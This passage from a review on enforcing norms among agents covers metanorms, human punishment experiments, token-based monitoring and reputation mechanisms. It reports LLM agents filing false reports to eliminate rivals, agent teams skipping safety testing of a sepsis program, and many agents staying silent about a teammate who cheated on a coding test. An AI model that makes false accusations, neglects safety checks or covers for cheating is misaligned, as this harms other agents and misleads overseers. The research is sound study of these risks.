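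Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. Each such punishment again lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. Each agent again notices a failure to punish with probability S, and agents punish it with the same vengefulness they show towards defectors.

Metanorms give agents a selfish reason to punish. If an agent ignores a defection, any of the 18 agents besides it and the defector can punish it, so its expected loss is 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV. With S = 0.2 and V = 0.5, an agent loses 16.2 points on average by ignoring the defection and 2 by punishing it. In all five of Axelrod's runs, agents became vengeful and stopped defecting. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

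The metanorm cannot restore a norm that has already collapsed. A lone vengeful agent among defectors would have to punish everyone else for failing to punish as well as for defecting. By the same kind of calculation as before, it would lose about 247 points a round by doing this, and the others would lose about 59 each.

### What longer runs showed

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can turn any population into any other.

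The metanorm works only while agents have some defections to punish. When nobody is bold, nobody defects, so vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and can drift up or down by chance as agents reproduce. If a bold agent appears after vengefulness has drifted far enough down, the norm collapses. Hardly anyone can see the few defections that do occur in a timid population. With S = 0.005, an agent that ignores a defection loses only 0.81 points on average even in a fully vengeful population, which is less than it would lose by punishing.

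Galan and Izquierdo then varied the settings:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Each digit mutates with a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses sooner and stays collapsed for longer |
| The costs of giving and receiving punishment under the metanorm fall to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| The gain from defecting rises from 3 to 10 | The norm survives in almost all runs |
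| Agents reproduce by winning contests between random pairs | The norm collapses quickly and almost certainly |

The second change was meant to be more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain as loudly about colleagues who said nothing. It reduces the expected loss from ignoring a defection to 16.2SV. Punishing a defector still takes 2 from the punisher's payoff, so it is worthwhile only if SV is above 0.12. But agents have a reason to defect only when SV is below about 0.024, which is too low for anyone to gain by punishing them. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, remark that collapse is unsurprising when an agent can lose more by enforcing the norm than by being penalised for not enforcing it.

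The third result is that a greater temptation to defect makes the norm safer, which looks paradoxical. Agents that gain more from defecting take bigger risks of being seen. Others then see more defections, those who fail to punish get caught more often, and vengefulness stays high. Reducing the penalty for defecting had a very similar effect. Both results depend on the assumption that one trait governs both punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them. If the traits were separate, Galan and Izquierdo expect that agents that follow the norm without bearing the burden of enforcing it would take over.

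### Attempts to repair the model

Some of these collapses come from details of the program. When no agent defects, all scores and their standard deviation are 0, so every agent qualifies for two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program made two copies of each agent and deleted half the copies at random, which speeds up the drift. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) describes a generation in which this step alone cut average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55.

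When they made only one copy of each agent in such cases, the norm collapsed in 13 per cent of 1,000 long runs, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the earlier work. The copying rule may not explain the whole difference, because the papers also describe mutation differently. Galan and Izquierdo give each digit a 1 per cent chance of flipping, while Mahmoud and colleagues describe a 1 per cent chance that one digit flips.

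The effect of mutation is also more complicated than the 2005 results suggested. In the version by Mahmoud and colleagues, 40 per cent of runs collapsed at a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, and none did at 0.01 per cent. In smaller batches of ten runs, collapse was most common at around 0.5 per cent. Some populations failed even without mutation, because they got stuck with agents that were both vengeful and bold.

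A more serious problem is how much the agents have to know. In Axelrod's game, an agent can punish another for ignoring a defection even if the punisher did not see that defection. If the punisher must have seen it too, the expected loss from ignoring a defection falls from 162SV to 162S²V. With S = 0.1 and V = 1, the loss falls from 16.2 to 1.62, which is less than an agent loses by punishing. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this restriction with agents that copied the traits of a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score. The norm survived a million rounds in every run without the restriction and collapsed in every run with it.

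Mahmoud and colleagues then replaced copying with learning from experience. Each agent keeps separate tallies of what it has gained or lost by defecting, punishing and failing to punish. If its total score is below average, it moves its boldness and vengefulness up or down by 1/7, except for an occasional random change. The norm survived in all runs, even when agents had to see the original defection. A mutant that doesn't punish shifts the others only slightly before they notice and punish it.

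The learning rule may partly explain this result, though. As published, it makes an agent with a below-average score more vengeful unless punishing has lowered its score more than failing to punish has. If the agent has done neither, the two losses are equal, so it becomes more vengeful by default. The agents also need to know the average score of the whole population, which they might be unable to find out in a real network without a centre.

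### How people punish one another

People often punish others even when they gain nothing from it. The best-known evidence comes from *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002). The researchers gave each member of a four-person group 20 units of money to keep or invest in a public good. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each member, so the investor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. If all four invested everything, each finished the round with 32 units instead of 20.

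The participants played six rounds with punishment and six without. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend one unit to take three from another group member. The experimenters formed new groups each round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punished player might invest more in later rounds, but this would benefit the player's new groups and not the punisher. Purely selfish players would therefore never punish.

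Most players punished at least once. In the last round without punishment, about three-quarters of players invested 5 units or fewer. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters invested 15 or more. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment mainly to negative emotions towards free riders. Axelrod's agents have no such emotions, which may be why they need a metanorm. A designer who wants software agents to behave like Fehr and Gächter's players would have to build in a willingness to punish, but selection by payoff might then remove it.

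Punishment costs both sides money, and in short experiments these losses sometimes exceed the gains from cooperation. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested in 2006 whether people would choose a system of sanctions. Before each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had joined the group with sanctions and was contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing. Those who switched did so for the higher earnings, and most of them also began to punish.

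### When high contributors get punished

People sometimes punish players who contributed as much as they did or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with more than 1,000 students in 16 cities around the world, and in some cities players often punished this way. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Where antisocial punishment was common, the option to punish raised contributions little or not at all.

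*Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same harmful effect in southern Europe. But in a game where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and left the players better off. The effect of peer punishment therefore depends on the task as well as the culture.

It is less clear why antisocial punishment is common in some places. It tends to occur where cooperation is low, but either could cause the other. The experiment in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied how many players cooperated. Antisocial punishment was more common when cooperation was high, so low cooperation may be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause. Unreliable enforcement makes the problem worse. In Salahshour and colleagues' experiment with noisy punishment,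 average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 units to 0.93 when the noise was high.

Axelrod's model leaves out punishment of the wrong targets, because its agents can punish only defectors and agents that fail to punish. Software agents may punish the wrong targets if they misread what another agent did or want to weaken a competitor.

### Why punishment can stabilise a harmful norm

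Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that agents can sustain a norm by punishing one another whether or not the norm benefits the group. They considered agents that follow a norm, punish anyone who breaks it and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Once such agents are common, an agent does better by following the norm as long as it would lose more from being punished than from complying.

Under Axelrod's payoffs, agents can hold one another to a norm that leaves all of them worse off. Suppose a norm requires each of 20 agents to destroy 10 of its own points every round, and everyone can see who obeys. An agent that refuses saves 10 points but loses 171, because each of the other 19 takes 9 from it. An agent that does not punish the refusal saves 2 points but loses 162 if the 18 other punishers each take 9 from it. No agent gains by deviating alone, and keeping the norm in place takes almost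 no punishment because hardly anyone breaks it.

This result concerns stability and doesn't explain how such a norm gets started. A few agents trying to impose it on a population that ignores it would suffer the same ruinous losses as the lone punisher in the norms game.

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. They had 232 students play a contribution game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Players could contribute up to 20 units a round, but the group got back no more than its members put in. In half the groups, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

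| What the group gets back per unit contributed | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 units | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions in both versions. In the second version, each unit contributed lost a fifth of its value, so the extra contributions left each player about 10.8 units worse off over the game, before counting the cost of punishment. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. Players could not tell who had punished them earlier, which makes revenge an unlikely explanation.

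A second experiment tested whether a norm lay behind this behaviour. Another 115 people read the instructions for the version that returned 0.8 units and rated how appropriate each contribution was. They could earn an extra 10 dollars by choosing the rating that most others chose, so their answers reflect what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Among those who saw records of games with punishment, people who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

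Abbink and colleagues suggest that the players applied familiar rules about fairness or generosity without checking whether those rules did any good here, but could not rule out that some players had personal moral commitments that did not depend on what others thought. The losses were fairly small, and contributions stayed far below the maximum. So the experiment shows that people will pay to enforce a norm that leaves their group poorer, but not that they will enforce every norm.

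Sanctions can therefore keep a norm in place, but they don't ensure that it is a good one, so something else has to. A designer can test whether obeying the norm helps the system, as the supervisor program on the ring road did before it changed a fine. Members can also choose between groups, as in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, where players saw that one set of rules paid better and moved to the group that used it. Abbink's players could not change groups. Agents that cannot leave, or cannot see how other groups are doing, may keep enforcing a bad norm indefinitely.

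### Paying an enforcer from a shared fund

Agents that do not want to punish can pay someone else to do it. Mahmoud and colleagues compare this to settlers in the Wild West who pooled their money to hire a gunfighter. The agents might pay a regular levy to one enforcer or set up a fund that rewards whoever punishes a violator.

Hiring an enforcer can avoid a lot of the waste that arises when punishers do not coordinate, as in Axelrod's game. If all 20 agents are fully vengeful and each has a 0.5 chance of seeing a defection (S = 0.5), a single defection attracts 9.5 punishments on average. The defector loses 85.5 points and the punishers lose 19 in total. One 9-point sanction from a hired enforcer would outweigh the 3-point gain from defecting whenever the probability of detection is above a third. It would take 2 points, or 0.1 from each of the 20 agents.

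Mahmoud and colleagues expect the levy to become too expensive if there are many defectors. With Axelrod's payoffs, however, sanctioning all 20 agents in a round would require a levy of only 2 points per agent, while universal defection leaves each agent 16 points worse off. That estimate leaves out the enforcer's pay and the cost of monitoring, but getting agents to contribute is probably the harder problem. An agent that does not pay the levy gets the same protection as one that does, so second-order free-riding returns in a new form.

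Agents that leave punishment to others are easier to deal with when punishment is financed through a shared fund, because a missed contribution is visible even when nobody breaks the norm. In the metanorms game, an agent's unwillingness to punish stays hidden until somebody defects, so vengefulness can drift down unnoticed. In a 2010 model by Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert, a shared fund did better than peer punishment if it was also used to punish agents that had not contributed, and worse if it was not.

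The extra stability has drawbacks. Agents that punish their peers spend nothing on punishment while everyone complies, but a fund has to collect its levy even then. A single enforcer also brings back much of the central authority that the system was meant to avoid. And an enforcer that earns a bounty for each sanction has a reason to report violations that never happened.

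## Who detects violations, and can their reports be trusted?

Fines and peer punishment both depend on somebody noticing the violation. Detection takes effort, because somebody has to read the posts, count the fish or rerun the code. Whoever does this also gains power over the agents it accuses and may use that power dishonestly.

### When nobody has the job of checking

Checking can lapse even among agents that share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine language-model agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and assigned each of the others a part. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by programs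 that a single agent wrote.

The teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across five models, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

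Agents that notice a violation may not report it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), 420 agents worked in teams with a scripted teammate that admitted cheating on a coding test. About 30 per cent mentioned the cheating in their final reports without being told to. Telling them that an auditor read the team's chat made little difference (31 per cent, against 29 per cent without the warning). The model mattered far more, with Claude agents reporting the teammate in 87 to 97 per cent of cases and agents running on the other five models in 0 to 20 per cent. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message. A platform that relies on voluntary reports may therefore detect very little, depending on which models its users run.

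### Paying for checks with tokens

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) develops an idea from *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* to give agents a selfish reason to check for violations. Its example is a website whose norms forbid abusive comments and copyrighted images. In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants to post something. Posting is worth 1 to the agent and requires one token. Another agent can check the post before it appears, which takes effort worth α. If the post breaks a norm, the site discards it and rewards the checker with tokens.

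Suppose first that agents break norms only by accident, in a share b of their posts. The reward for finding a violation is then 1/b tokens, so a checker earns one token per check on average. If b is 0.2, a checker finds a violation in one check out of five and earns 5 tokens for it. A token lets an agent make one post, which is worth 0.8 on average because the site discards a fifth of all posts. If a check takes effort worth 0.1, the agent gives up 0.1 now for about 0.8 later.

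Tokens have no other use, so an agent that already has plenty gains little by earning more. Each agent therefore volunteers only when it has fewer than k tokens. The best k depends on how many other agents volunteer. If many do, each gets few chances to earn, so it should start volunteering before it has nearly run out.

Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, some value of k gives a near-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy. Agents then check every post, and since a check in this model never misses a violation, no violating post reaches the site.

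The agents do the monitoring themselves, and the site spends nothing on it. Tokens only move between agents. A poster gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker's reward. When violations are accidental, each agent pays as much on average as it would if violators paid the rewards instead. An agent that never checks still receives a token occasionally, but it runs out more often and misses chances to post.

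The scheme needs no fines, and agents gain nothing by rejoining under another name, because newcomers start with no tokens. Random selection also protects against a simple fraud where one agent breaks a norm on purpose so that its partner can find the violation and collect the reward. The partner is unlikely to be the one who checks that post, and the pair is just as likely to pay a reward as to receive one.

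If there are too few tokens in the system, agents often have too few to post. If there are too many, everyone has at least k tokens, so nobody volunteers and checking stops. In simulations with 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent and k = 5, the distribution of tokens settled after about five rounds per agent, even when the tokens were very unevenly distributed at the start. There is also a second equilibrium in which nobody ever checks, so the designer has to announce the strategy agents should follow and hope that enough of them adopt it.

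Monitoring is also not always worth the effort. If each published violation does harm C, checking every post improves the total only when C exceeds (b + α)/b. With b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, C must exceed 1.5, which is more than a post is worth to its author.

### When agents break norms on purpose

Perfect enforcement is impossible in this system if violations are deliberate. Like an inspector who keeps the fines, checkers earn nothing when everyone complies, so they would stop checking and violations would return.

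Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove a similar result for blockchains, which are shared records that many independent computers maintain and check. They call it the Verifier's Dilemma. If checking takes effort and honest work always passes, no scheme of rewards and penalties can make it an equilibrium for everyone to work honestly and everyone to check, unless some of them choose at random.

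Alechina and colleagues therefore accept a small rate of attempted violations, β\*, which the designer chooses. Suppose an honest post is worth 1 to the agent and a forbidden one is worth κ if it gets through, where κ is greater than 1. The site has posts checked with probability 1 − 1/κ and decides whether to check a post only after the agent submits it. A forbidden post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so it is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as an honest one.

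The reward for finding a violation is now 1/β\* tokens. If β is the share of posts that have broken the norm so far, the site adjusts the probability of a check to

1 − β\*/(βκ)

If κ is 2 and the designer accepts attempted violations in 2 per cent of posts, checkers look at half the posts and earn 50 tokens for each violation they find. Violations get through in about 1 per cent of posts. If attempts rise to 4 per cent, the site raises checking to 75 per cent of posts, and a violation is worth only 0.5 on average. If attempts fall to 1 per cent, checking stops and violations become attractive again.

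The designer can in theory make β\* as small as they like, but a small β\* requires a lot of tokens. At 0.1 per cent, a single agent has to pay the checker 1,000 tokens for a discovery. In a system of 1,000 agents and 2,000 tokens, at most two agents could have that many. Alechina and colleagues also simulated a version in which several agents pay one token each. It settled just as quickly, but they tested it only with accidental violations and rewards of 5 tokens.

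The equilibrium is also fragile because agents are indifferent between honest and forbidden posts at the target rate, so only the site's adjustments keep them at exactly 2 per cent.

A system can plant violations so that checkers' rewards don't depend on real ones. Several blockchain proposals do this by inserting deliberate errors, or "flags", and rewarding verifiers for finding them. If 2 per cent of the posts on the website were planted violations worth 50 tokens each, checkers would earn an average of one token per check even if every agent followed the rules. The site could then have every post checked, and no agent would benefit from a deliberate violation.

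### When a violation is a matter of judgement

The token system assumes that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once a checker points it out, so a false accusation earns nothing. But agents may honestly disagree, for example about whether an encyclopedia article is balanced, and then nobody can quickly confirm whether the checker was right.

*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) uses peer prediction for such cases, judging each report by how well it agrees with other agents' reports. A randomly chosen committee votes on each post, and the majority decides. A member who votes against the majority pays one token to the post's author. Members who vote with the majority receive a reward from the author if the post is rejected and nothing if it is accepted.

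Suppose that 10 per cent of posts are bad and each member of a ten-person committee misjudges 10 per cent of posts. The paper's formula sets the reward at about 9 tokens. If the other members vote honestly, a member's average earnings are then roughly:

| Strategy | Tokens per vote |
|---|---|
| Read the post and vote honestly | 0.7 |
| Always vote to accept, without reading | −0.1 |
| Always vote to reject, without reading | just below 0 |

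Honest reading is the best strategy here if a token is worth the effort. Having ten readers for every post is a lot of work, so Alechina and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding five more only if fewer than four of the first five agree. This brings the average below 5.5 readers per post.

This scheme can deter deliberate violations without tolerating a fixed share of them, because honest mistakes always leave something to find. But the committee can also settle into accepting or rejecting everything, since each member only needs to match the others. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the norm enforced. Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted errors, so that a verifier who doesn't check cannot expect to earn anything if the others are honest.

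### Agents that report their rivals

These schemes assume that agents want tokens or other payments and have no other reason to accuse anyone. Ye and Steinhardt studied the opposite case, in which reporting earns nothing directly but can get rid of a competitor. Their simulations ran for 15 rounds in three environments:

| Environment | Number of agents | How an agent earns points |
|---|---|---|
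| Marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users each vote for one post at most |
| Chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 | Pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the winner |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Each agent takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake that holds at most 3,000 |

Half the agents in each simulation were meant to comply and half were not. In some simulations, the non-compliant agents were the copies trained on bad advice and insecure code. In the others, Ye and Steinhardt instructed them to win at all costs, to look for ways of eliminating rivals, or to eliminate rivals through false reports. The four kinds of non-compliant agent and three environments make 12 settings.

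Any agent could report another and give a reason. The sanction was removal, after which an agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Under the simplest mechanism, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, one report was enough to remove an agent.

This mechanism failed in marketing and in the chatbot competition when the non-compliant agents were the specially trained copies. These agents filed many false reports, and compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators. Their training material had not mentioned reporting. Some stated their motive in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training.

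In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the mechanism removed violators faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent benefits when any rival disappears, because the users' votes go to the remaining agents. In the fishery, an agent that takes too many fish harms the others more than one that holds back, so the others have good reason to report the greedy agents.

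False reports are still a risk in fisheries, because removing an agent that fishes with restraint also leaves more fish for everyone else. Agents instructed to win at all costs falsely reported so many others that most agents were removed within three rounds.

Marketing agents filed false reports at roughly the same rate in groups of 16 and 64, although removing a rival gained them about 17 times less in the larger group. With 16 agents, removing a rival raises the average from 4 votes per agent to about 4.27. With 64 agents, it raises the average from 1 to only about 1.02. The similar rates are still consistent with strategic reporting, because agents lost nothing by filing a false report under this mechanism, so even a tiny gain made it worthwhile.

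Agents can also report too few violations. In early trials of the chatbot competition, agents concentrated on writing good answers and rarely reported even obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt had to add an instruction reminding every agent to consider whether its last opponent had broken a norm.

### Checking the reports

In the other four mechanisms, a small language model called the verifier examines reports. It reads the norms, the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, but not the accused agent's private reasoning.

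Under Checked, the verifier examines every report, and an agent is excluded only if the verifier finds a clear violation. A dishonest agent can still file a new false report every round without penalty, and each report uses computing power.

Backfire also penalizes the reporter, removing it if the verifier rejects its report. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes agents that make an honest mistake. The verifier can be wrong too, so a compliant agent risks removal each time it files a report.

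RepVote and EscRepVote instead keep a reputation for each reporter. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent, and the verifier checks the accusation only when that score reaches a threshold. The verifier then resets the score, and each agent that contributed to it gains reputation if the accusation was upheld and loses reputation if it wasn't. An agent that keeps making false reports stays in the system, but its reports count for less and less.

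In RepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here α and β are constants that set the starting reputation, not the effort and violation rate of the token system. Ye and Steinhardt use α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3. They also set the threshold at 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough for a check.

Because RepVote weighs valid and false reports equally, an agent can protect its reputation by mixing accurate reports with false ones. An asymmetric version counts each false report k times, where k is now a penalty factor. EscRepVote also makes each false report count more than the one before. The first has a weight of k, the second 2k and the third 3k, so the reputation becomes

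(α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

With k = 3, an agent that has filed three valid and three false reports has these reputations:

| Update rule | Calculation | Reputation | Valid reports needed in total to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 5/(6 + 3) | 0.56 | 6 |
| Asymmetric | 5/(6 + 9) | 0.33 | 18 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 5/(6 + 18) | 0.21 | 36 |

Two reports at a reputation of 0.56 or 0.33 are enough to reach the threshold and start a check, but four are needed at 0.21. The difference between the rules grows with the number of reports. An agent that files 300 reports, with the accurate ones first, can make 100 false reports under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and 9 under the escalating rule before its reputation drops below 2/3.

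The escalating rule eventually silences honest agents as well. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls to about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.38 after 400, and it keeps falling. Simulations of 15 rounds were probably too short to show this. A system that runs for longer might have to let old mistakes expire.

### How the five mechanisms compared

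Ye and Steinhardt tracked what share of violators and what share of compliant agents each mechanism had removed by each round. Their score compares this record with random removal. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The best result in each setting is in bold:

| Environment and type of non-compliant agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
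| Marketing, trained on bad material | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, told to eliminate rivals | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to report falsely | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained on bad material | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
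| Chatbots, told to eliminate rivals | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to report falsely | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained on bad material | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, told to eliminate rivals | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to report falsely | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

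Verification nearly always helped. According to the paper's text, Checked beat Naive in all 12 settings, but its table shows a tie at 0.92 in the fishery setting with agents told to report falsely.

Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other mechanism. It did best against agents that lied constantly, because their own rejected reports got them removed. But it had the worst result in the table, 0.72 in the chatbot competition with specially trained agents. That was worse than removing agents at random or acting on every report without checking it.

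EscRepVote came first in only four of the 12 settings but first or second in 11, and its lowest score was 1.77. It also needed less verification than Checked in eight settings. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend it to designers who do not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. A designer who expected many false reports would do better with Backfire.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each result is an average over eight repetitions. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different values of k, they ran EscRepVote again with k = 3 and only four repetitions. The score for marketing with specially trained agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76, and the score for chatbots told to win was 3.13 instead of 3.93. EscRepVote's third place in marketing, at 3.25 against 3.38 and 3.26, therefore means little, and so do some of its narrow wins.

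The scores also depend on an automated judge, a larger language model than the verifier, which decided who had really broken a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the more expensive judge found. Some reports that the study counts as false may therefore have been accurate. An agent could also learn to write posts or accusations that mislead the judge or the verifier, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test this.

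The simulations also fixed half the agents as compliant and half as non-compliant from the start, whereas real agents may be honest until an opportunity arises. Agents did not find out whether the verifier had upheld their reports, so they had little chance to learn that lying damaged their reputation. EscRepVote's results come from filtering out unreliable reports and do not show that it deters agents from making them. All three environments are also much simpler than a real platform, where agents come and go and have many more ways to interfere with one another.

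To get more reports, Ye and Steinhardt suggest giving small rewards for accurate ones and requiring agents to regularly review a randomly chosen agent. Rewards would make the reputation system more like the token system and bring the same risk that two agents stage a violation to collect the reward. Random assignment would make this harder and would also prevent agents from choosing to review only their closest rivals.

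## Does a sanction work only as a price?

Most of the models so far treat a sanction as an amount that an enforcer subtracts from a violator's payoff. The sanction then works like a price. An agent breaks the norm if it gains more than it expects to lose, and nothing else about the sanction matters.

On a second account, a sanction also informs the violator and any onlookers that a norm exists and that somebody broke it. Agents may then give the norm some weight of its own. If m stands for this weight, the deterrence condition becomes

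(p − e)s + m > g

On the price account, m is always 0. If it isn't, a sanction can change behaviour by changing m as well as by its size. Suppose an agent gains 2 from a violation. If m = 0, it complies only if the average sanction exceeds 2, but if m = 1.5, an average above 0.5 is enough. A sanction might also lower m. An agent with m = 2.5 complies without any sanction. If a fine averaging 1 leads it to regard the violation as something it can buy, m may drop to 0, and the agent would then break the norm because its gain exceeds the average fine.

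### How a norm gains weight in a simulated agent

In *Dynamic Sanctioning*, Villatoro and colleagues compared the two accounts using a Prisoner's Dilemma simulation. They call a penalty that only changes payoffs "punishment" and one that also signals the norm "sanction". "Bare penalty" and "norm-signalling sanction" are clearer terms.

An agent in this model recognises the norm only after it hears at least two messages from cooperating agents telling others not to exploit their group, and observes ten actions that follow or defend the norm. Agents that have recognised the norm use norm-signalling sanctions, and the rest use bare penalties. A few agents hold the norm from the start.

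Each agent also keeps a salience score between 0 and 1, which measures how important the norm seems to be in its group. These events change the score:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself cooperates or defects | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| It sees another agent comply | +0.33 |
| It sees a defector go unpenalised | −0.66 |
| It sees, gives or receives a bare penalty | +0.33 |
| It sees, gives or receives a norm-signalling sanction | +0.99 |
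| It hears someone state the norm | +0.99 |

The program adds up the weights, scales the total down and adds it to the previous score. If only the responses to defections counted, bare penalties would raise salience when agents penalised more than two-thirds of defections. With norm-signalling sanctions, it would be enough to sanction 40 per cent of defections.

Two drives then determine how likely the agent is to cooperate. The self-interested drive shifts the agent towards whichever action has just raised its payoff. The normative drive grows with salience, so it corresponds to m. High salience also makes an agent more likely to sanction defectors, which raises salience for others.

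### What the signal added

With a penalty of 3, norm-signalling sanctions established cooperation and bare penalties did not. The signal also made enforcement cheaper, because agents needed fewer penalties. The table gives the average total penalty per time step, with a fixed penalty of 5 and with one that agents adjusted to the number of defectors:

| | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
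| Bare penalties | 24.4 | 10.9 |
| Norm-signalling sanctions | 7.9 | 4.3 |

With a fixed penalty, the cost fell to about 32 per cent, a saving of 67 per cent, but the paper's text mistakenly gives the saving as 32 per cent.

Norm-signalling sanctions also made cooperation harder to disrupt. When Villatoro and colleagues added new defectors after 5,000 steps, cooperation survived 200 of them under norm-signalling sanctions, but 100 were enough to make it collapse under penalties alone.

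In *The Normative Power of Sanction. A Simulation Model*, Andrighetto and Villatoro switched off all enforcement after step 600. Agents that had experienced norm-signalling sanctions kept complying for longer, which would give a designer time to restore enforcement. Other benefits were smaller in this version. The total cost was 17 per cent lower, at 51,515 instead of 62,300. A penalty of 3 worked only if at least 70 of the 100 agents held the norm from the start.

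These results depend heavily on the weights. The designers set a norm-signalling sanction to raise salience three times as much as a bare penalty, drawing on research with people. The simulations show what would happen if agents weighed norms this way, but not whether real agents do. The agents in *Dynamic Sanctioning* also ignore what they lose by penalising others when they decide whether to penalise again, so the model largely avoids second-order free-riding.

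### Penalties and messages among people

In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues tested the idea on 144 students in Valencia. The students played a public goods game in groups of four for 30 rounds and could contribute up to 20 units each round. In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could use costly penalties, some could send messages, and some could do both. Each message stated how much "one should contribute" and gave one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would be consequences otherwise.

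| Average contribution | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30, after enforcement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Bare penalties only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Penalties and messages | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could use both penalties and messages contributed the most. They used penalties less than a fifth as often as groups with penalties alone, and earned 31 per cent more than those groups in rounds 11 to 20. Messages alone worked about as well as the combination for the first five rounds, but contributions then fell because players could ignore the messages without consequence.

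The groups with only penalties had contributed less from the start, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their contributions rose by 70 per cent from the level of their first ten rounds, almost as much as the 76 per cent rise in groups with both options. The difference was clearer after enforcement ended, when contributions in the groups that had used both stayed slightly above their starting level, while those in the other groups fell to about 60 per cent of theirs.

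The messages may have worked partly through the price, because they named an amount and could include a threat. A selfish player could use them to work out how much to contribute to avoid a penalty. Such a player would have stopped contributing once penalties ended, so the lasting effect is better evidence for the second account. But the groups had fixed members, and some players may simply have learned to trust one another.

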